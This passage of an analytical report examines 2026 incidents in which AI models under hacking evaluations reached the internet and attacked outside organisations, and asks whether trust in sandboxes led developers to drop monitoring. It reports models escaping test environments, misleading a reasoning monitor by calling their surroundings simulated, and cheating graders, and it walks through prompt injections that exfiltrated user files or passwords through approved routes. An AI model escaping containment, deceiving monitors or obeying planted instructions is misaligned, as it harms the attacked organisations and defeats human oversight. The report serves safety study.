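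About 76 hours passed between the models' first contact with the internet on 8 July and the first confirmed leak of secrets from Hugging Face's servers. Even if monitoring had taken a day to detect the internet access, staff would still have had two days to stop the evaluation.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One such monitor would have missed Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. Anthropic says it is working on the problem. A monitor that checks which machines a model contacts wouldn't depend on the model's explanation, so it should be less likely to fail in this way. But it may have trouble detecting an attack that passes through an approved server, so the two monitors would work well together.

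All these results come from the companies that built the safeguards and concern a few incidents those companies had already studied. They are good evidence that other safeguards could have helped in July, but much weaker evidence of how often the same safeguards would catch an attack nobody has seen before.

### Other companies and outside reviewers

Scientific American reports that a testing error at Meta also gave a model internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects in the article to treating all these incidents as one kind of failure. OpenAI's models found a way out of their test environment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. He thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the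 models.

That is close to right but a bit too simple for OpenAI and AISI, which both had security monitoring that eventually raised the alarm. Neither combined live monitoring of each model's work with someone ready to end the run. Martin's distinction still helps show which containment tests would have been useful. A check of the network connection before each run should have caught the accidents at Anthropic and Meta. AISI would have learned nothing new from that check, and OpenAI's sandbox might well have passed it because there was no direct connection to find.

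Outsiders have examined the three cases to very different degrees. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings about incidents without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. AISI said in August that it was also arranging a review with METR.

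Some of METR's other work on Anthropic is easy to confuse with that investigation. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of an August company document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on that document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. A longer METR report in November examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Neither the review nor the November report can confirm what Anthropic says about its test environments.

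METR has called for investigations that go further than the one at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active during an incident, what caused the model's behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. It accepts that this could take weeks or months. To explain why the safeguards were missing, investigators would also need the messages and approvals from before each test, because a transcript of the model's work can't show what the engineers believed when they switched the classifiers off.

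## Deployments in which one safeguard took another's place

Developers who switch off a classifier for a hacking test can say the test requires it. When a company replaces a safeguard in an everyday product, outsiders often can't tell whether it did so because the new one protects people better or because it is less of a nuisance. The best-documented examples involve coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer.

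At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had to ask permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. In October 2025 the company added a sandbox in which Claude can run commands without asking, provided they change only files in the project folder and contact only approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

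It is hard to show that containment led anyone to reduce another safeguard in the hacking tests, but Anthropic has said that it did so in its products. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, states that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." This shows that engineers at a leading developer regard less oversight as one of the benefits of good containment. It doesn't show how Anthropic decides whether to monitor its own tests, because the sentence is about the approvals that users give.

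### Approvals that nobody reads

The main argument for replacing the old safeguard is that it had mostly stopped working. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused only 13.6% of these requests. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

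The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer with a real database at stake would probably check more carefully. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a study of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some prompts are also impossible to judge. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

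People had therefore begun to give up this safeguard before they had a sandbox to trust. Anthropic says it noticed the problem within weeks of launch and built the sandbox in response. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to work quickly rather than from greater trust in the agent.

Users hand over more control with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users may have switched from checking each step to watching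 for trouble, rather than given up oversight.

That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of it. Turns without approval stops may cover more work, which would give the user more chances to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. The common reasons for interrupting were mostly about getting the job done, such as supplying missing technical information (32%) or finding Claude slow or excessive (17%). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something that nobody can restore.

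### What the sandbox was tested for

The 84% figure measures the drop in permission prompts that users see, and it would be the same even if the sandbox failed to contain the agent. *Beyond permission prompts* claims that the sandbox fully isolates even a successful prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, but it gives no results from attempts to break out. Anthropic did publish the sandbox's code, so outsiders can look for flaws.

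The product's documentation is more cautious. Anthropic explains that the built-in sandbox restricts only the commands Claude runs, while Claude's file tools and some add-ons still work directly on the user's machine. It tells users to review these limits before relying on the sandbox. More generally, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps the agent within bounds only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

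One failure involved Claude Cowork, a product for office work that runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own server, which the product needs. In a case that an outsider reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files through that server to the attacker's account. Like OpenAI's package server, Anthropic's server was an approved route that could do more than its designers had considered. Anthropic now blocks any request that carries somebody else's key.

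Cowork also shows that containment can weaken monitoring even if nobody becomes less careful. Companies often run security software that checks employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it couldn't monitor what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Some failures, though, support Anthropic's preference for containment. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks whether an action matches the user's wishes is little help when the user typed the instruction, but a sandbox that blocked the outside address would still have stopped the theft.

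### Replacing the person with a classifier

The better-tested replacement is auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether Claude may take an action. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can still approve each action themselves.

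Anthropic published several tests of the classifier, including an early one in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Auto mode blocked 89%, people 13.6% | The testers were not protecting their own work |
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped at Anthropic | An early version missed 17% | Few cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% |
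| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Misses fell from 12% to 7% after improvements | The company had seen some of these attacks when it made the improvements |
| 72 prompt injections, ten attempts each | None succeeded | Only 0.09% succeeded against its newest models even without auto mode |
| Real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged | Serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones | Users chose their own mode, and may have used each for different work |

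This is much more than most companies publish when they replace a safeguard, and it includes work by outsiders. In the prompt injection result, though, ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent tests. By the rule of three, having no successes in 72 scenarios means that attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The models also resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so their training probably explains most of the result.

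The tester study also suggests that Anthropic would have gained little by keeping the prompts as a second layer. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, so using both checks would still have let through 110. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed, so the two checks tend to fail on the same commands. However, a person who saw two prompts a day instead of two hundred might do much better, which is a good reason to save human approval for the most doubtful or drastic actions.

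Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review each action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly allowed an action, it had detected the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

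*How we contain Claude across products* is also somewhat unclear about whether auto mode can stand in for a sandbox. A footnote describes auto mode as a layer of protection inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one", but the main text says it is designed to compensate when no sandbox is available. A user who turns on auto mode without a sandbox is relying on it to compensate in this way.

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under the old system, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead and rejected 7. Codex found another way to proceed in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask a person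 in the other 3.

In tests, the reviewer caught about 90% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped and 99% of certain prompt injections. These results concern requests to leave the sandbox. For the 93% of actions that stay inside it, safety depends on the sandbox and the model's own training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model might do things inside the sandbox that the reviewer never sees, and they recommend additional protection such as monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI had not connected this monitoring to its hacking tests when its models attacked Hugging Face a few months later.

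Both companies also expect people to use the new safeguards to do more. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes and can leave Claude running for hours. More work creates more chances for something to go wrong. On the tester figures, however, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so the number of dangerous commands would have to rise nearly eightfold before auto mode let through more than people did. A careful reviewer who used to catch 95% would face more risk after switching to auto mode, even with the same amount of work.

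### When mistakes are easy to undo

Another way to reduce interruptions is to make mistakes easy to reverse. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that this could tempt developers to let agents guess more. An agent can only estimate what its user wants, so a cautious design makes it stop and ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. If the system can cancel a booking or release a payment automatically when something goes wrong, a developer who wants a smoother product can lower the threshold and let the agent act on weaker guesses. Bhatia and Neuman call this moral hazard, since other people bear some of the consequences when the agent guesses wrong.

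Lowering the confidence threshold for acting without asking is often reasonable. If a mistake is 100 times as bad for the user as an interruption, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. If automatic recovery makes a mistake only 5 times as bad as an interruption, the agent needs to be only 80% sure.

The danger comes from mistakes that nobody can undo. If 1 mistake in 20 still costs 100, the average mistake costs

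0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75

and the agent should be about 90% sure before it acts. A developer who overlooked those mistakes and set the threshold at 80% would let the agent take actions with an expected cost of up to 1.95, almost twice the cost of asking. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of an agent that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. If the rental application then breaks down, software can cancel the application, but it can't get back a non-refundable deposit.

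Claude Code treats some actions more leniently because they are easy to review and reverse. In auto mode, edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier, and Anthropic points out that users can review them through version control, which keeps a history of changes. This seems sensible and doesn't show that the company has become careless elsewhere. Irreversible actions also appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent actions, although that is still about 8,000 actions and Claude did the classifying.

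Bhatia and Neuman call their argument a hypothesis that they haven't measured in working systems. They want to keep automatic recovery but count each use against the record of the agent that caused the problem, much as airlines record near misses. They also want the threshold to depend mainly on whether an action can be reversed, which would correct the mistake in the calculation above.

### A test car in Tempe

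Uber's self-driving car programme did almost the opposite of what the coding companies did. It removed automatic protection and a second person, and relied on one operator to pay attention.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo fitted with the company's automated driving system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what had happened to the car's safeguards.

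Volvo built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own computer was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because the system raised too many false alarms, and it expected the operator to step in if necessary.

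Until the autumn before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car. The second mainly recorded data, and a new screen allowed one person to do both jobs. The NTSB accepted that the screen simplified the operator's work, but found that removing the second person put more demands on the remaining operator and took away a backup.

The operator that night had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the journey and looked up only about a second before the impact. Uber prohibited phone use and the car had a camera pointing at her, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

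The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Approving the fiftieth prompt without reading it is much the same problem, though the operator had even less to do between emergencies.

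Tempe is a clear case of substitution, but it is not clear that misplaced confidence caused it. Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking and a practical one for removing the second operator, and neither depended on believing that one operator would be enough. Yet each change made Uber rely more on that operator, and it had little evidence about how well operators paid attention. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on, so the technical conflict had evidently been solvable. It also returned to two operators and began monitoring their attention as they drove.

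### When safeguards let a stronger model proceed

Safeguards can also affect how dangerous a model AI developers are willing to use. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access is now routine. It credits better training and safeguards with making failures less likely, but acknowledges that the possible damage keeps growing. It also says that not using capable agents now means giving up more, so trust in safeguards was only part of the reason for the change.

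Safety frameworks turn this kind of decision into a rule. A company whose model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability may proceed once it judges the required safeguards sufficient. Airlines won permission to fly twin-engined aircraft farther from airports in the same way, and the principle is sound if the evidence is good. But "sufficient" is loosely defined, since outside raters have found almost no measurable thresholds for safeguards in the published frameworks.

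The three leading companies attach this condition to different stages. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that, before release, a model with "High" capability have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at the more dangerous "Critical" level needs them during development too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a company governance body to find a model's safety case adequate before general release, and extends the review to large-scale internal use for some capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, is built around published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

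Requirements that take effect at release don't cover capability evaluations done before then. OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies earlier, but only after the company has concluded that a model may be Critical. Developers often learn this from the evaluation itself, so the first tests of a new model may take place before anyone knows that it needs the stricter safeguards.

The companies also make exceptions for competition. OpenAI's 2025 text lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's rewrite went further by dropping its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI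 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This removed a safeguard, but the reported reason is competition, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence that Anthropic trusted its containment too much.

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic did hold back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged that releasing it could do too much damage. It said it expected models with similar abilities to become suitable for wider release as safeguards improved and other organisations strengthened their defences. A framework is meant to make developers wait for better safeguards before releasing such models.

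The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a harder test of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and gave only a small group of testers its full hacking abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's account does not attribute the release to confidence in a sandbox. The safeguards are aimed mainly at customers who might misuse Astra, so they offer much less protection if the model attacks someone on its own initiative during a test with its refusals switched off.

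## Whether trust in containment caused the missing safeguards

Trust in containment is one of at least five possible explanations for the safeguards missing from the hacking tests of 2026. The organisations may have left safeguards out because they interfered with measuring what the models could do. Competition may have rewarded companies for working fast. Nobody may have been responsible for the whole test environment. The organisations may also have kept settings they had chosen for weaker models. More than one explanation may apply to a single test, because a classifier may have been off for one reason and nobody watching for another.

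The ratings below are rough judgements based on the organisations' own accounts, which contain little from before the tests.

| Missing safeguard | Measurement | Trust in containment | Competition | No single owner | Old settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three organisations: classifiers | Likely | Possible, except at AISI | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Anthropic: a check of the internet connection | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible |
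| Anthropic: live monitoring | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| OpenAI: monitoring of the models' reasoning | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| OpenAI: a decision to stop the run in June | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
| AISI: live monitoring | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

Competition is marked "possible" in every company row because companies always have rivals. For the same reason, it can't explain why a company used one safeguard and not another.

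### What measurement can explain

Developers need to remove a safeguard for a capability evaluation only if it would change the score. A classifier that blocks hacking would clearly change it. Checking the internet connection wouldn't, because engineers can do that before the model starts. Reading the logs the next day wouldn't either, because the model has finished by then.

It is less clear whether live monitoring interferes with testing, since a monitor will sometimes stop a run by mistake. If a model solves half its tasks and the monitor wrongly stops 2% of runs, counting those runs as failures lowers the score from 50% to 49%, and engineers can correct this by repeating them. Less than six weeks after halting its hacking tests, Anthropic had resumed the internal ones with a new classifier that ends a run when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The company doesn't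 say whether scores changed, but it evidently found that it could run the tests with live monitoring.

Training is different, because a model that loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic had to modify its classifier for training to avoid encouraging this. That could be a good reason to leave a live monitor off a training run, but the break-ins at outside organisations happened in evaluations.

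At OpenAI, the lack of monitoring may even have made the measurement worse. The company wanted to measure whether its models could find and exploit flaws by themselves. OpenAI says that most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, and that its grader didn't check how they had got it. Unless someone reviewed what the agents did, those that cheated could be mistaken for skilled hackers.

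The effort of reviewing transcripts doesn't explain much about the missing safeguards at Anthropic. The company began its review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, using transcripts it already had. It missed a fourth, but it found serious problems quickly once it had a reason to look.

### When trust in the sandbox broke down

If a developer ran tests without monitors because it trusted its sandbox, we would expect it to stop the tests or add monitors once it lost that trust. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found signs that models had reached the internet, and it added live monitoring before restarting them.

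But AISI also stopped its tests soon after discovering an attack, and it had known all along that its models were online. Anthropic may likewise have been reacting to what its models had done, not just to the open connection.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the trust explanation less well. It resumed its hacking tests two days after taking the compromised package server offline, although one of its teams had seen models reach the internet in May. Either the repairs restored OpenAI's confidence in the sandbox, or the decision to continue didn't depend much on that confidence.

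AISI's case shows that a monitor can be missing for reasons other than misplaced trust in containment, so a missing monitor isn't, by itself, evidence of such trust. Misplaced trust could still have led the companies to omit safeguards.

OpenAI's monitoring of other work is a better comparison. The company monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, which presumably had access to real company code, but not of the models in the hacking tests. We would expect that difference if OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain the tests. However, OpenAI also monitored many of its frontier training runs, and it says its research sandboxes were used for both training and evaluation. If the company monitored some work in those sandboxes but not the hacking tests, trust in the sandboxes can't be the whole explanation.

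One likely reason is that training can reinforce cheating, so developers want to catch it however secure the sandbox is. Another likely reason is habit, since OpenAI says its monitoring had historically focused more on coding agents than on research. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the monitored training runs used these sandboxes.

### The run that continued in June

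On 27 June, on-call staff let OpenAI's test continue despite signs that models were moving around the research network. They may have trusted the network's outer boundary to hold. They may also not have known that colleagues had seen models get past it a month earlier.

These explanations are compatible, because poor communication can let false confidence persist. If the staff didn't know about the May escapes, both explanations probably apply. If they did know, trust in the boundary is a poor explanation, and they must have had some other reason to continue, such as thinking that this was normal for a hacking test.

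They may also have lacked the authority or tools to stop it easily. Since the incident, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and building tools to halt evaluations quickly across the company. That suggests that stopping one in June was harder than it should have been.

People also dismiss warnings when they have no sandbox to rely on. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The warnings were about task quality, so trust in containment had little to do with why reviewers dismissed them.

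The outside investigators couldn't settle the question, because OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### Shared responsibility and old settings

Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the internet connection, and each may have assumed that the other had. This fits well with Sagan's argument about shirking among guards. Divided responsibility also helps explain how both companies could trust a sandbox that neither had checked. After the incidents, Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

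Old settings probably mattered at all three organisations. Anthropic began its hacking evaluations in February 2025 with a much weaker model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a set of 40 challenges. It says a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside is real. That is a belief about how much damage a model could do rather than about containment. A company might skip monitoring because it thinks an escape would be harmless, even if it doubts the sandbox would hold.

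AISI describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in frontier evaluations. It now requires its staff to justify internet access, which it previously allowed by default in its hacking tests. When a safeguard is off by default, trust in containment may not be the reason, because a team that reuses last year's settings may not think about the sandbox at all. Trust played a part if the team reviewed its settings for a new model and left the monitor off because of the sandbox.

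### What an AI race experiment can show

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave under competitive pressure, although in a much simpler setting than an AI company. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

The researchers had pairs of participants play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

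A winning or tied player might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that varied between groups.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

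These shares leave out the first round. The rules strongly rewarded taking slightly more risk than a cautious rival, even in the most dangerous version. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and both players always choose Safe. Each gets 9 units from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the race and earns 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing it all. The expected payoff is

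0.9 × 110.4 ≈ 99

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's taste for gambling would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other differences, the gap between risk levels was no longer statistically significant.

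The strongest pattern was that people copied their rivals. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

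The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. It also can't compare competition with trust in containment, because the players knew the exact odds of a setback and had no safeguard to misjudge. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a leaky sandbox can hurt another company. A short game between two strangers for a few pounds is also very different from a decision that a company's engineers, lawyers and executives may discuss for weeks.

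If AI companies copy each other as these players did, a company should be more likely to drop a safeguard soon after it learns that a rival has done so. AISI has no models to sell, so commercial competition is a poor explanation for its missing monitor, though developers' release dates may have put it under time pressure.

### Evidence against the trust explanation

Anthropic's behaviour in the spring of 2026 is some evidence that better containment doesn't generally make developers neglect monitoring. The company expanded its monitoring of the machines themselves alongside the stricter network controls it introduced from early April. It moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and its product teams paused work on most new features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

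This is also evidence against a simple explanation based on competition, since the work took time that Anthropic's rivals could have used to get ahead. But Anthropic was still under pressure to move fast. The company admits that before the freeze it was producing training environments faster than it could check them.

The effort is good evidence that a developer can strengthen containment and monitoring together. But it is a weak test of risk compensation, because Anthropic acted out of worry that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. A better test would come later, once the new controls had worked for a while and managers were looking for ways to save time.

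Anthropic may have overlooked its evaluations during this effort because it thought they were well contained. It may equally have overlooked them because it was focused on protecting its own systems, which outsiders' test machines couldn't reach.

### The cases nobody publishes

The published cases are a biased sample, because public registers of AI incidents and hazards have nothing to record when a company quietly replaces a monitor with a sandbox and has no accident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in one such register. According to its AI-written explanation, a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

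Suppose a company runs 100 tests in sandboxes it trusts and leaves the monitor off in 60 of them. One sandbox in 10 leaks, and a monitor always stops an escape. On average, six tests will end in an incident, and all six reports will describe a trusted sandbox and a monitor that was off. The company might also leave the monitor off in 60% of tests in sandboxes it distrusts, or in none of them. The six reports would be the same in either case, but only the second case would suggest that trust led the company to leave the monitor off.

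The bias could run in either direction. The public doesn't hear about companies that dropped a monitor because they trusted a sandbox and happened to avoid an escape, and it rarely hears about companies that trusted a sandbox but kept the monitor and stopped an escape early.

The known cases also did not all come to light independently. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack after Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. A developer that has never searched its records may have had similar incidents without knowing. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations, so the number of known cases may grow.

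### Records that could settle the question

To find out whether trust in containment leads developers to drop other safeguards, researchers would need records of ordinary tests as well as accidents. The most useful records would list the date of each test and the safeguards active in it, starting well before a company introduced a new sandbox and continuing long afterwards.

A before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough, because a company might cut its monitoring for unrelated reasons. It would help if some teams got the sandbox earlier than others. Suppose one team monitors 80% of its tests before getting the new sandbox and 60% afterwards, while a team still using the old one goes from 80% to 75% over the same period. The estimated effect of the new sandbox is the difference between the two changes:

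(60 − 80) − (75 − 80) = −15 percentage points

This estimate assumes that both teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption would be doubtful if the company gave the sandbox first to the team with the most dangerous work. The estimate would be more convincing if the order of the rollout depended on something unrelated to risk, such as when each team's computers were due for replacement. Cohen and Einav's study of seat belts similarly relied on chance differences in the timing of state laws.

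If every test were independent, researchers would need about 260 tests per team in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. But a team probably chooses its safeguards once and reuses them for hundreds of runs, so researchers would need many teams, possibly more than a single company has.

The records should also include:

- the model, the length of the run and the tools it could use, since a team might keep every safeguard but take on riskier work
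- the date and stated reason for each decision to omit a safeguard, to show whether it came before or after the decision to rely on the sandbox
- the team's estimate, written before the test, of how likely the sandbox was to fail
- tests that the company cancelled or postponed because it didn't trust the containment

The written estimates matter because a new sandbox may not change engineers' confidence in containment. If monitoring fell most where engineers had become most confident, trust would be a likely cause. If it fell equally everywhere, researchers should examine budgets and deadlines more closely.

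The discovery of a flaw in widely used sandbox software would provide another way to test this. Users would have a reason to trust the sandbox less, although their tests hadn't changed. Researchers could check whether those users added monitors and whether they removed them after the flaw was fixed. A company might keep the monitors because it had learned they were useful, so the reasons its staff gave at the time would matter too.

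An investigation of a single accident can recover some of this evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. Most of this access would help explain what the models did. Interviews are more useful for explaining why safeguards were missing, but staff who know how a test ended may misremember how worried they were beforehand.

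Researchers could also run an experiment without waiting for a company to change its sandboxes. They could give safety engineers the same plan for a hacking test but randomly vary how it describes the sandbox, for example as untested or as having survived 300 escape attempts. The engineers would then choose which other safeguards to require. If researchers also varied the deadline and whether a rival had just released a model, they could compare the effects of trust and competitive pressure. Engineers might choose more carefully in an experiment than at work, but unlike the players in the race experiment, they would be deciding which safeguards to require.

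## Rules that keep one safeguard from replacing another

A company can make safeguards harder to drop without knowing why its engineers drop them. Chemical plants and refineries do this by limiting how much a safeguard can reduce the calculated risk. In 2026, AI developers began writing rules with a similar purpose.

### How process industries count safeguards

In layers-of-protection analysis, process engineers estimate how often a particular problem occurs and multiply that by each layer's probability of failure. They then compare the result with the highest frequency the company will tolerate.

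Suppose a tank starts to overfill once every 10 years, and the company will tolerate one spill in 10,000 years. An automatic valve should shut off the flow, but it fails 1 time in 100. An alarm also tells an operator to stop the pump, and that fails 1 time in 10. The expected number of spills a year is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

which just meets the target.

Engineers may count a layer only if it is independent, dependable and auditable. An independent layer still works after the original fault and after any other layer has failed. A dependable one usually has to work at least 9 times in 10. An auditable one can be tested, and the plant keeps records of the tests. If the valve and the alarm both rely on the same level sensor, they aren't independent, so the engineers count only the valve. The tank then spills once in 1,000 years, ten times the allowed rate, and the company has to install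 another sensor or find another layer.

In the hacking example, the company guessed that 10% of containment failures would also disable the monitor, because the model could escape through the machine that stored the logs. A process engineer would give that monitor no credit for reducing the risk, which leaves a probability of 0.01, ten times the company's limit. This overstates the risk, since the monitor would still catch most escapes. But the company no longer has to rely on a guess it can't defend, and it has a good reason to move the logs.

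The method allows one safeguard to replace another if test results justify it. The company can remove the alarm and still meet its target if tests show that the valve fails only 1 time in 1,000, but it can't do so just because the plant's staff trust the valve.

### Faults that stay hidden until someone looks

A stuck shut-off valve looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it or the tank overfills. Let λ be the rate at which valves stick and T the time between tests. Right after a test, the valve works. The chance that it has stuck then climbs to about λT just before the next test, so the average over the interval is about

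λT / 2

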